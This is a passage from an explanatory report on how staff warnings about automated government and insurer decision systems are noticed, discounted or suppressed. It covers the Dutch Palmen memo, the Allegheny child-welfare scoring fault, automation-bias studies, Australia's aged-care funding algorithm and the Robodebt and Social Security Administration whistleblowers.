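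Blankestijn writes in *Schriftelijke verklaring van G.H. Blankestijn* (2020) that he directed the branch from September 2011 to November 2018, so he was the director who received the memo. PwC, which names no official except Palmen, reports that the memo did not greatly shock the director. He already knew the outlines of the case from the Ombudsman's questions, and he thought the court's ruling and the Ombudsman's inquiry carried more political and administrative weight than the memo. Since mid-2016, the branch had also no longer suspended benefits before checking parents' documents. The director did not pass the memo to the director-general, the head of the tax administration, because he wanted to wait for the Ombudsman's findings.

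His reasons for waiting are understandable, but the delay had a drawback. Although an outside investigator can establish what an agency did wrong, only the agency's own staff can tell its leaders in advance that they agree. As far as PwC could establish, nobody sent the memo to the Ombudsman either.

The managers responded by ordering a review of how the branch made decisions in CAF cases, which produced a set of process charts in June 2018. PwC did not examine whether anyone put the improvements into practice. The managers also formed a working group to seek a solution with the lawyer who represented some of the parents. It met on 16 and 23 March, and probably again on 29 March, since one team leader remembered a third meeting and the management minutes of 28 March refer to one the next day. According to those minutes, staff were examining 48 appeals and had found "many instances of carelessness".

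Palmen had another appointment on 16 March, and the group met without her. Its members later disagreed about whether they had discussed her memo, and some said they did not know it. But one of them referred in a 17 March email to the memo "that we got yesterday", which suggests that someone handed out paper copies. A team leader who had received it by email on 15 March could not remember seeing it before it became public.

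The group rejected her main proposal, objecting that a settlement would deprive parents of the right to appeal and that parents might get more if the branch first worked out what it owed them. The argument had merit, though it was weaker for parents who had a lawyer to advise them on the terms. The branch also insisted on documentary proof from the parents before it paid. The lawyer answered that staff had mishandled proof before by leaving documents unread, replying late and arguing about what counted. She wanted one sum for all her clients plus damages, for which the branch saw no legal basis.

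Two meetings in April and May 2017 ended without agreement, one of them after Palmen had to interrupt a row between the lawyer and an official. The lawyer suspended the talks in June. They resumed after the Ombudsman's report and finally broke down in September. Meanwhile, the branch reassessed many objections and decided them in the parents' favour, according to an internal note from August.

According to the ministry in *Herziene antwoorden*, managers followed up the memo by discussing it and setting up the group, but did not carry out the memo's recommendations in 2017. When a committee of the Tweede Kamer debated the memo in December 2022, its chair said that the tax administration had not followed the advice. These statements are compatible, because the managers accepted that there was a problem but kept the rule that had caused much of it, that parents had to prove their case to the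 branch's satisfaction before they got anything.

### How the memo stayed out of later inquiries

No one sent the memo to the management team's secretary, who would have put it into the standard format and filed it in the meeting system and on the shared drive. The memo had no date, addressee or signature. Palmen kept her copy on a personal drive. Other copies were in the mailboxes of managers and a few staff, and one was in a paper file. PwC found no sign that anyone had planned this. The ministry attributes it to haste, because the away day was the next chance to tell the director.

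Over the following three years the memo stayed out of one search after another.

| When | What officials or auditors were looking for | Why the memo stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2018 | Documents on CAF-11, mainly on shared drives | Nobody had filed it there |
| July–November 2019 | Memos to the state secretary, after a request by the broadcaster RTL Nieuws | Nobody had sent it to him |
| March 2020 | Evidence of when the ministry's leaders knew of the problems | Government auditors thought it added nothing on that question |
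| August 2020 | Documents for the parliamentary inquiry | It had not reached the deputy director-general or anyone higher |

The tax administration's IT auditors carried out the 2018 search to check whether parliament had received complete information. They searched by file and folder name, not by the contents of documents. PwC (2021) explains in its appendices that the shared drive could not be searched by text. The auditors also left out mailboxes and all but one of the personal drives. According to a question from members of parliament, Palmen's file had "CAF-11 Hawaii" in its name, so a search by name would probably have found it if the auditors had looked where it was stored.

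The auditors could also have asked their contacts about the memo. Two of those contacts had been members of the 2017 working group, and one of the two had received the memo by email. But the auditors' task was to search the drives rather than question people. The ministry sees no reason to suspect that anyone withheld the memo on purpose, though it concedes that contacts who knew about it should have offered it.

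On the morning of 4 June 2019, officials told Snel about the review that had found the CAF-11 investigation unsound, and he wondered whether anyone had raised doubts earlier. Palmen was by then working elsewhere, but a colleague who knew her asked her. She sent the memo at 12:20, and three more officials had it by 14:10.

That same day staff began work on a set of fact sheets to help draft a letter to parliament and prepare ministers for debates. The sixth was to set out what had been known about CAF cases between 2013 and 2019, and it referred to an internal memo of 2017. On 5 June an official asked a colleague not to distribute the memo further or save it in the ministry's document system. The official later said this was meant to keep the reconstruction of the memo's history clean. On 7 June staff replaced the sheet with one about the childminding agency, and the new sheet did not mention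 the memo.

PwC found no clear explanation for the replacement in the documents or its interviews. Some interviewees said officials had established that week that the memo had never reached the top of the organisation, and presumed this was why the reference disappeared. The managers from 2017 whom PwC interviewed said nobody had consulted them about the sheet. Nobody had asked Palmen to contribute to it either.

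PwC found no evidence that the finance minister, the director-general, the ministry's secretary-general or Snel received the memo itself before mid-October 2020. But the director-general and secretary-general were among the officials who received the draft fact sheet that mentioned it. On 11 June, staff archived the drafts with a note for Snel's information.

In August 2020 Palmen sent her memo to the official who was collecting documents for the parliamentary inquiry. That official did not pass it on, because the inquiry had asked for information that had reached the deputy director-general or higher. Members of parliament then found the reference in the old draft of the fact sheet and asked for the memo by name. By mid-October, 24 officials had received the memo by email. The ministry gave parliament a redacted copy on 20 October, gave the inquiry the full text on 28 October, and gave parliament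 the full text on 4 December.

Most of these searches filtered by the recipient's rank. That makes sense for finding out what a minister knew, but it works badly for finding out whether staff gave warnings, because it misses warnings that managers kept to themselves. Those warnings are worth finding because they were not passed on.

### Disputes over what the memo shows

In October 2020 the state secretary told parliament that the memo was another example of critical signals from staff receiving attention far too late. The manager who had led the 2017 working group protested in an email on 26 October. The manager wrote that the team had taken up the memo with Palmen's cooperation, and that the director-general and state secretary in office during that work had followed everything and agreed. The manager asked whether the 2020 state secretary had received the documents showing this, or whether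 they were inconvenient.

Nobody PwC interviewed confirmed that the leaders had agreed. The manager refused to take part in the investigation, although PwC obtained the manager's mailbox. The rest of the email is better supported, since the talks with the lawyer did take place and Palmen attended them.

The director's and director-general's accounts also differ on a smaller point. The director remembered discussing CAF-11 and the Ombudsman's inquiry, but not the memo, in their fortnightly meetings. The director-general said they had not discussed CAF-11 in March 2017. Both may be right if the director was thinking of later months.

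Officials who were involved in June 2019 told PwC that the memo mattered little by then because its contents were already known from the court ruling and the Ombudsman's report, the new review went further, and they were busy finding a solution for the parents. Parliament's rapporteurs on the PwC report disagreed. In the Tweede Kamer's *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022), they argued that the memo would have made a difference to an advisory committee on the affair led by Piet Hein Donner, which had described the system as harsh but had not mentioned culpable conduct.

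The rapporteurs have the better argument. By 2019 other sources had superseded the memo as an account of what went wrong in CAF-11, but none had replaced it as evidence of what managers had been told, and when. A committee that reads only court rulings and an Ombudsman's report can conclude that officials applied a hard law too strictly. That conclusion would be harder to reach if the committee knew that in March 2017 the branch's own specialist had called the branch's conduct culpable and recommended compensation.

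PwC's reconstruction has limits. The firm interviewed 38 people and searched the mailboxes of 53, but an official who had received the memo in June 2019 was too ill to be interviewed, and Snel declined to let PwC inspect his private phone, which he said held no work correspondence. The ministry keeps no record of who prints which documents. PwC also did not judge anyone's conduct. The ministry had promised staff that it would not use the findings in disciplinary proceedings unless they pointed to intent or a suspected crime. This promise probably helped PwC get interviews, but it made the report a poor basis for holding anyone responsible.

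### Palmen's position afterwards

Palmen left the branch in May 2017, two months after writing the memo, but the known chronology does not support a simple account of reprisal.

When Palmen arrived, the branch placed her temporarily between the management team and the branch's four divisions, with a member of the team as her contact. At the end of 2016, the managers decided to move her post into one of the divisions, where it would no longer be directly under a member of the team. They thought the arrangement was not working and that a separate structure for professional standards did not fit their model. Palmen heard about the decision around the new year and disagreed with it. PwC gives the decision as one of the reasons she left, without listing the others.

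The managers reduced the standing of her post about two months before she wrote the memo, so the memo cannot have caused that decision. The decision may still count as sidelining in the ordinary sense, because it distanced the managers from the person whose job was to tell them when they were breaking the law. They had also asked her in early December to look at CAF-11, so the timing does not rule out friction over what she was already finding. After she left, the management team asked her to stay involved in the discussions on CAF-11, which would be odd if it wanted to silence her. The dates do not fit this well, however, because the second and last recorded meeting with the lawyer took place on 8 May.

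The ministry asked PwC only to trace one memo and reconstruct one week in June 2019, so PwC's report cannot show whether managers moved or disciplined other tax staff who complained. Palmen's case is weak evidence either way, because she held a senior advisory post, managers had asked for her advice, and giving it was part of her job. A caseworker who objected to stopping a parent's benefit would have had none of those advantages. Most posts in the branch required only a basic vocational qualification, and the operational teams had almost no one with specialist legal knowledge whom a caseworker could consult.

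By 2022 the ministry had made the benefits branch a separate directorate-general, so that warnings from staff would reach the leadership faster. It also told parliament that the whole organisation must be able to show why it departed from advice and how it dealt with warnings. A record of this kind from March 2017 would have had to include the managers' reasons for refusing a settlement, which the working group never wrote down.

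Palmen later became the state secretary responsible for handling the affair. She held that office in September 2025, when another internal memo raised a problem with the treatment of the parents, concerning documents withheld from them.

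## Whether staff notice wrong outputs, and why managers discount their reports

Staff cannot check a machine-learning risk score on paper, as they could a Robodebt debt, so wrong scores may be harder to notice. The best evidence on whether staff notice them comes from a software fault in Pennsylvania.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016 Allegheny County began showing a risk score to the child-welfare hotline workers who decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Two statistical models, trained on county records from 2010 to 2014, produce the score. One predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and the other predicts whether someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest result for any child in the case, on a scale from 1 to 20. If the removal score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval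 to close the case without an investigation.

Database queries had been returning zeros for some of the facts the models used, a fault discovered after the launch. The tool therefore showed workers some wrong scores, though most were close to the right ones. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done up to December 2017. Their data covered 11,802 calls, from before and after the launch, in which the workers had a real choice.

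The workers paid attention to the tool. Before its launch they investigated 58% of the cases it would have put in the supervisor-approval group, and afterward they investigated 71%. But they went against it more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

| What the tool showed | Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | All others | About 30% |
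| Supervisor's approval needed to close | All | 66% |
| Supervisor's approval needed to close | Flag was a mistake | 57% |

The workers were mostly right to doubt low scores. When social workers investigated cases with a score of 11 to 15, they accepted for services more than half of those whose score had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the others.

The Allegheny staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the top band, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. Even in the top band, they investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had flagged by mistake, compared with about 45% of calls overall. In a system that looks for benefit fraud, a score that is too high is the error that harms an innocent person, so the Allegheny result is less encouraging for such systems than it first appears.

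The comparison may also make the workers look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores later, when some records had changed, such as who was listed as the perpetrator, so some of the "correct" scores may reflect facts that came to light after the worker's decision. They thought these changes probably mattered less than the zeros.

The workers seem to have corrected individual cases without discovering the fault. A worker who saw in the county's database that a family had a long history could ignore a low score and order an investigation without needing to report anything, and the queries kept returning zeros for other families. Overrides serve as a warning only if someone collects them and looks for what they have in common. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have detected the fault if the screen had displayed the facts behind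 each score, though they might also have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records.

The workers could also open the underlying records and had learned the job before the tool existed, which may not be true of other staff. The researchers did not know whether people hired later would do as well. An office with high turnover, like the British asylum units, will soon have few staff who have worked without the software.

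### Advice that contradicts the file

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and to ignore, or not look for, evidence against it. Studies have repeatedly found it in pilots and clinicians. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands that looked for it in government.

Participants played school board members who had to dismiss one of three new teachers. They saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. The researchers told all participants that the score was 95% accurate, but told some that a machine-learning algorithm had produced it and others that human consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.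 The table shows how many dismissed the teacher with the lowest score. The last row is calculated from the odds the researchers reported.

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | About 5% | About 8% |

Citizens treated the two sources alike, and large majorities overrode both. The civil servants were significantly less willing to follow the algorithm. They answered the survey a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair, and a third mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the source of the score made no significant difference. The scandal may well have made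 officials wary, and if so, the effect could fade.

The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The researchers gave the teacher with the lowest score either a Dutch or a Moroccan surname. In the second experiment, 12.3% of participants of Dutch descent dismissed her when she had the Moroccan name, and 8.6% did when she had the Dutch one. This is weak evidence, because the difference is statistically significant only in a test that ignores the possibility of a difference in the other direction (p = 0.042, against 0.083 in the ordinary test). Most of the gap came from participants who received the consultants' advice (12.9% against 6.2%). The gap was smaller among those who received the algorithm's advice (11.6% against 10.6%), but the sample was too small to show that the two sources differed. The civil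 servants in the third experiment dismissed the teacher less often when she had the Moroccan name than when she had the Dutch one.

These experiments showed the written evaluation on the same screen as the score, so the contrary evidence was easy to use. A caseworker with a queue has to look for that evidence, and much of automation bias is the failure to do so. Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely more on such tools. Both studies also concern numerical scores and predate the text generators that some agencies now use.

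### Silence and the deaf effect

Staff who notice an anomaly may still keep it to themselves. In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser described a general reluctance to pass on bad news, which they called the MUM effect. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees, and 85% of them said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen in a bad light, which would damage relationships they valued. A sample of 40 is more useful for understanding why staff keep quiet than for estimating how often they do.

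A warning can also reach the right manager without changing anything. Mark Keil, who studies failing software projects, and his colleagues call this the deaf effect, in which a decision maker fails to hear, ignores or overrules bad news and carries on. In experiments on IT projects, Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative Partner or Opponent*, found that people took a warning more seriously when they saw the messenger as a partner. If the same is true of benefit systems, compliance officers and internal auditors start at a disadvantage, because their job is to find fault with other people's work. But a good relationship does not guarantee that managers will act on a warning. Dutch managers had asked Sandra Palmen for her advice and still did not carry it out.

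### How many odd cases are enough

Managers often have a statistical reason for discounting a report. Suppose an agency claims that its system gets 2% of cases wrong, and a caseworker checks 50 files picked at random. If the claim is true, she should find about one wrong file. The chance that she finds exactly k is:

C(50, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(50 − k)

Here C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k files from 50. Adding the terms gives the chance of finding at least a given number of wrong files if the agency's claim is true.

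| Wrong files out of 50 | Chance if the error rate is 2% | Expected number of such caseworkers among 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26% | 53 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 16 |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | 3 or 4 |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | Fewer than 1 |

Two or three wrong files are weak evidence against the claimed 2% error rate. With four, the claim looks implausible, because at that rate only about one sample in 56 would contain four or more.

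The manager, however, has 200 caseworkers, each of whom has checked 50 files. Even if the claim is true, three or four of them will find at least four errors by bad luck, and those are the caseworkers who will write in. There is a nearly even chance that at least one of the 200 finds five. A manager who hears only from people with alarming samples therefore has good reason not to accept the first report as proof. But it takes little effort to have someone check another 50 files drawn at random. If four are wrong again, luck is a poor explanation, since nobody chose the second sample for looking bad.

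The same arithmetic can also show that several weak reports are strong evidence when combined. Suppose the manager picks ten caseworkers in advance and each finds two errors in 50 files. Each result is weak evidence alone, because a quarter of all caseworkers would find that many by chance. But if someone adds up the counts, the total is 20 errors in 500 files, where the agency's claim predicts ten. The chance of finding 20 or more is about 0.3%, so the combined result is as strong as one person finding five errors in 50 files.

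A low count is not very reassuring either. If the true error rate were 6%, three times what the agency claims, a caseworker checking 50 files would still find fewer than four errors about 65% of the time.

Real files also seldom reach a caseworker at random. If hers come from complaints or the top of a risk ranking, she will see a higher error rate than the system has overall, and a manager can fairly point this out. A single coding fault can spoil a whole group of cases. Because the formula assumes that errors are independent, it can overstate how much evidence such a cluster provides about the overall error rate. The cluster is still worth investigating, because it may lead to the fault.

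### Suppliers and budgets

A manager who wants to investigate a report may lack the technical evidence to do so. Osman, Paul and Weil (2025), in *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare*, examined the algorithms that American states use to decide who qualifies for home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Private companies build many of these algorithms, and proprietary restrictions and technical complexity often make the details hard to obtain or understand. When a caseworker reports a strange result, the people best able to explain it may work for the company that would be at fault for an error.

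Osman and colleagues also compared five states' algorithms and found that they gave significantly different results for the same person under the same federal requirement. A caseworker could not have noticed this, because she sees only her own state's result.

Osman and colleagues obtained minutes of meetings between Nebraska and the consultants who were building its algorithm. The consultants had offered to adjust it so that a smaller share of the people already receiving care would qualify, if the state wished. Osman and colleagues are campaigning against this kind of automation, and the minutes they describe don't show that Nebraska accepted the offer. But the offer suggests why managers may be unable to act on staff reports. If an agency has set a threshold to fit a budget, a caseworker who reports that a client got too little help is describing the intended result, and her manager can't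 correct it without finding the money. Robodebt's managers were in a similar position once Cabinet had approved a measure expected to save A$1.1 billion.

### An algorithm that Australian assessors cannot override

Since 1 November 2025, Australian aged-care assessors have had to accept the level of home-care funding that an algorithm assigns to an older person. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns one of the Support at Home programme's eight funding levels, which run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. A mistake of one level can change the person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*.

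The funding algorithm is closer to a set of fixed rules than to machine learning, and the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls it "rules-based". Internal emails and guidance in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) describe its layers. Legislation sets out the first two, which cover what a person can do and how well existing help meets their needs. The third adjusts for complicating factors with regression equations (formulas fitted to data), which the legislation does not contain. The department developed the system from about 22,000 assessments in a 2023 trial. According to Hindustan Times, experts used people's answers to estimate how much support they needed. There is no public evidence that anyone tested whether those amounts led to good outcomes.

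The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the trial data, and the firm mainly considered whether the data could support a system that ran alongside human funding decisions. Taylor Fry said that the possibility of keeping a human decision maker was important to its opinion, and that it had not examined whether the system was good enough to do without one. It also urged further validation of the data. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, though the timing does not prove that the government was counting on savings.

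Just before the change, officials prepared a script for phoning the organisations that employ assessors. They justified the change by saying that the legal criteria for each level allowed no other result and that outcomes would become "consistent and equitable". The first reason explains why assessors had to comply, but not why the government removed their power to depart from the result, because the criteria were the government's own. Assessors could still depart from the result to recommend residential care or certain short-term help, such as end-of-life care.

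The script also included an answer for anyone who asked what would happen if the client, the assessor or the official approving the decision disagreed with the algorithm. Only the client or the client's registered supporter could ask for reconsideration, and they had to do so within 28 days. Assessment organisations could email questions and feedback.

The software still had an override button and a prompt for a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and to deal with those outside the guidance through its contracts with the assessment organisations, taking a "supportive and educational approach" at first. An override in the Australian system therefore became a sign that a contractor was not following the rules, whereas in Allegheny County it recorded a worker's doubt about a score. An assessor who thinks a result is wrong could also be tempted to change the answers until the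 software produces the level they think is right. There is no published evidence that assessors do this, but it would spoil the data that the department relies on to monitor the algorithm.

Clients' appeals are a poor substitute for warnings from staff, because a client often does not know how the algorithm reached its result and the assessor who understands the case cannot appeal. About 800 people had asked for a review by mid-2026. Among the outcomes Aged Care Guide lists, reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59% of those they ruled on. Another 215 people withdrew, and 102 requests had no legal standing. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 59% figure is weak evidence of the overall error rate, but it is a good reason to check a random sample of decisions.

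The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published an investigation on 26 October 2026. He found the department had administered the system unreasonably, and he recommended a law letting the officials who approve assessments substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He also criticised the department for not using complaints enough to detect faults, SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* reports.

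Anderson said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". Both descriptions are fair, because the equations are simple enough to check but outsiders could not check them while they were unpublished. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, and Anderson said it was not yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce results.

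His investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he said many outcomes were inappropriate, but without a measured rate this does not show how well the algorithm works. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) also lists flaws in the tool among the programme features that too often speed up older people's decline.

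### The government's reply

The department replied to Anderson that it had tested the tool's questions in 22,000 live trials in 2023 and had used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This seriously weakens the department's defence, because assessors could still depart from the tool's result in those years. The department only "noted" his recommendation on overrides.

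Ministers had already made some concessions on human oversight. When the health minister, Mark Butler, ordered a three-month review of the tool in June 2026, human oversight was outside its scope (Egan, 2026, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*). Within weeks, the Senate passed an opposition bill to restore the override, with the governing Labor party voting against it, and the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised a separate mechanism (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). It will let assessors refer wrong decisions to the department in exceptional circumstances and should start in January 2027. Anderson doubts that it will be enough (UA.News, *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*).

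The government has also announced an independent review, due to report in the first half of 2027. A Senate committee called for the law to be changed immediately, without waiting for the review (Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*).

### The case for limiting overrides

The department's argument about consistency deserves more weight than its critics give it. If assessors can raise a client's level, two people with the same needs may get different amounts because different assessors visited them. Money is also limited, so a generous override for one person could lengthen the wait for another. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for the level of help that officials had already approved.

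Overrides can also introduce bias. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Judges were more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a Black one, according to a study by Megan Stevenson that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in Allegheny County and did not find it. After the county adopted the tool, workers investigated slightly fewer reports about Black children and slightly more about white children. An agency can measure bias in overrides only if it records who overrode what.

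Staff can be wrong as well. In Allegheny County, the share of investigations that ended with the family receiving services or already having an open case rose from 37% before the launch to 44% afterwards. Other things may have changed at the same time, but workers seem to have chosen better cases once they paid some attention to the score, even with the fault. A manager who had let them disregard it freely might have lost that gain.

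In Australia, the department had not checked that all assessors held the clinical qualifications their jobs required, according to UA.News. This weakens the argument for letting every assessor override the algorithm's result. It also weakens the department's case for relying on the algorithm, which uses answers entered by the same assessors.

None of these objections justifies a complete ban on overrides. An agency can restrict them to senior staff, require a reason for each one, and compare their use between assessors and between groups of clients. Managers could then use the reasons to produce the pooled count that no single caseworker can. The Australian software already prompts staff for reasons.

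## How staff who report problems are sidelined, and how often

An agency can learn from records of when staff override its software, but managers can also use them to identify staff who disagree with it. Former employees of naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, described such a workplace in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (Ross and Herman, 2023), an investigation for the health news site STAT.

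### Targets and discipline at naviHealth

naviHealth managed rehabilitation stays for patients in Medicare Advantage, a programme in which the US government pays private insurers to cover older and disabled people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, used the records of past patients to predict how many days of rehabilitation a new patient would need. UnitedHealth has said that the prediction was only a guide. But internal documents showed that for 2023 managers had set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the days predicted. Former employees told Ross and Herman that anyone who missed the target risked discipline, including dismissal, even if Medicare's own rules justified the extra days.

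Suppose a case manager has 30 patients, and the algorithm predicts 20 days for each, or 600 days in all. If the company applies the 1% target to her average, she can exceed the predictions by six days in total. One patient who gets an infection and needs another week would put her over that limit. If the company applies the target to each patient separately, she can exceed each prediction by less than five hours.

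The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but the evidence of punishment is weaker because it comes from people who had left the company. A target like this still lets managers penalise disagreement before anyone has given a warning. A case manager who doubts a prediction and keeps a patient in care ends up with worse figures. If she later reports the algorithm and loses her job, the company can cite those figures as the reason.

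### Three options for a Robodebt officer

Jeannie-Marie Blake, a compliance officer who worked on Robodebt, described similar pressure in that scheme, which used no AI. In The Guardian's *I am a robodebt whistleblower* (2025), she wrote that managers used performance targets and threats of underperformance notices to suppress dissent. Daily emails reminded staff that they could lose their jobs if they discussed their work with anyone outside the team.

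Blake is suing the Commonwealth of Australia in the Federal Court over her treatment. She says she objected to averaging people's incomes when staff knew casual workers earned different amounts each fortnight. She alleges that in about mid-2016 her team leader told her she could carry on with the work, ask for a transfer or find a job outside the public service (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*).

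If the team leader did say this, it may have been an honest description of Blake's position, because a team leader could not change a scheme that Cabinet had approved. But all three options left Blake's objection unanswered, and two would have taken her off the work she objected to. An agency that offers transfers to staff who object loses the people most likely to notice the next error, even if it punishes no one.

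In her article, Blake says managers gave her and others who raised concerns a shorter version of the same choice, "resign, transfer or comply". Both accounts come from her, so the article does not independently confirm the allegation. Testimony from colleagues who received the same answer would be stronger evidence.

### Closer checking and conduct warnings

Blake alleges that her treatment got worse when she volunteered to give evidence to the Royal Commission in January 2023. According to her claim, a director she told about her plan warned her to be careful because "this could cost you your job if you're not telling the truth". In an earlier interview for The Mandarin's *Services Australia employee told she might lose her job for speaking*, she said someone had also warned her that she was unlikely to be promoted if she testified.

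Of the two alleged remarks, only the warning that testifying would end the witness's chances of promotion has no innocent reading, because she would lose those chances even if she told the truth. Telling her to be truthful is ordinary advice, even if a reference to her job makes it intimidating.

Blake alleges that after she testified, the agency checked more of her work than usual. When she asked her team leader why, he allegedly replied, "I don't know, I've just been told to." If that is accurate, the decision came from someone above him, and that person's emails or memory would contain the reason. She also alleges that he told her not to bring in a mug, sold by an online retailer, with her face and a line from her testimony on it, because it might offend others.

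Blake stopped working at Services Australia in May 2023 and applied for incapacity payments under federal workers' compensation. She says that while she was absent, she had to take a call from a superior about the Royal Commission's final report. She alleges that the superior told her staff who had breached the code of conduct could be officially warned, suspended or dismissed. The alleged remark was conditional, and the agency may have had reason to tell many employees something similar, because the inquiry's findings led to conduct investigations. It could still sound like a threat to someone on sick leave who had testified against the scheme the commission examined. Knowing whether colleagues who had not testified got the same call would help to show whether it was a threat or a routine notice.

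The Commonwealth reportedly denies that it received Blake's concerns about the lawfulness of Robodebt or any other agency process. The denial does not address how her managers treated her afterwards, but it could defeat part of her case, because managers cannot punish someone for a warning they never received. Much may depend on what counts as a concern about lawfulness, since a frontline officer can identify an unlawful calculation without citing the statute that forbids it. According to her claim, Blake objected that averaging was wrong, and Neilson (2026), in *Robodebt whistleblower alleges workplace mistreatment*, describes her as having raised the scheme's "validity, unfairness and ethics".

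Blake's evidence to the Royal Commission was public, so the Commonwealth can hardly deny knowing about it. As of late July 2026, her allegations were set out in a further amended statement of claim, and no ruling on them had been reported. She is seeking damages for hurt and humiliation, and for the difference between her normal wages and her compensation payments.

### Exclusion at the Social Security Administration

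Charles Borges, who had a far more senior job than Blake, complained that colleagues stopped sharing information with him. He became chief data officer of the US Social Security Administration in January 2025 and was responsible for the security and proper use of its data. His warning was about data security, not the outputs of an AI system.

On 26 August 2025, Charles Borges's lawyers sent a disclosure to the leaders of four congressional committees and to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints. Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025) sets out his allegation that members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had made a live copy of the Numident database, which holds the details people submit when applying for a Social Security number,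 including their place of birth and their parents' names. The copy was in a cloud environment that DOGE staff controlled and that, according to Borges, the Social Security Administration's own security staff did not oversee.

On 12 June, before Borges warned about the plan, a career official in the information office sent managers a risk assessment that rated DOGE's request for full control of the cloud environment as very high risk. The official warned that developers with that control could open the system to the public and that unauthorised access to Numident would be "catastrophic" for beneficiaries, and recommended not using real data. On 23 June managers approved DOGE's control of the environment but said that nobody should move the data until they understood how to monitor it. Borges later heard that a DOGE-affiliated official had approved the transfer anyway.

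Under agency policy, a risk of this size needed the chief information officer's written acceptance. According to the disclosure, he was one of the DOGE personnel involved. Requiring a senior official to accept a risk in writing creates a record of who accepted it, but does little to stop a project that the official supports.

Borges resigned on 29 August, three days after the disclosure. In his letter, printed in full in The Handbasket's *'Intolerable': SSA chief data officer and whistleblower resigns in blistering email*, he wrote that he had suffered "exclusion, isolation, internal strife, and a culture of fear" after reporting his concerns. He wrote that leaders had rebuffed or ignored his repeated requests for information and that some employees had been told not to answer his queries. He called his departure a constructive discharge, a legal term for a resignation an employer forces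 by making the job intolerable.

Borges was left out of discussions even though, as chief data officer, he could be held responsible for data transfers that he could not see. He gave this as a reason for leaving. An employer can push out someone in his position without dismissing him, by withholding the information he needs until staying becomes a legal risk.

Borges's letter leaves it unclear whether he was excluded because of his reports. He also wrote that little information was shared across the agency and that executives were afraid to raise questions. A current employee told The Handbasket that "everyone is afraid to get fired at any moment". If new leaders were hiding a project from the whole agency, they would have kept it from the chief data officer whether or not he had complained. In that case, the secrecy came first and led to his warning. An instruction not to answer Borges in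 particular would be better evidence of reprisal, especially if it came after his first report.

### The government's later admissions

In February 2025, trade unions sued to keep DOGE away from personal records at the Social Security Administration (SSA), and on 20 March a judge temporarily barred its access. On 16 January 2026, the Justice Department told the court that some of the SSA's earlier statements about what DOGE had done there were incomplete or wrong. The unions' lawyer sent this notice to the appeals court in *AFSCME v. SSA* with a covering letter (Swift, 2026).

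The government's admissions partly match Borges's disclosure.

| Subject | Borges's account, August 2025 | Government's account, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access after the court order | Staff received instructions on 21 March to restore access for two DOGE employees; the security office revoked some access on 24 March | A DOGE member searched personal records until about 9:30 on 24 March; access ended around noon |
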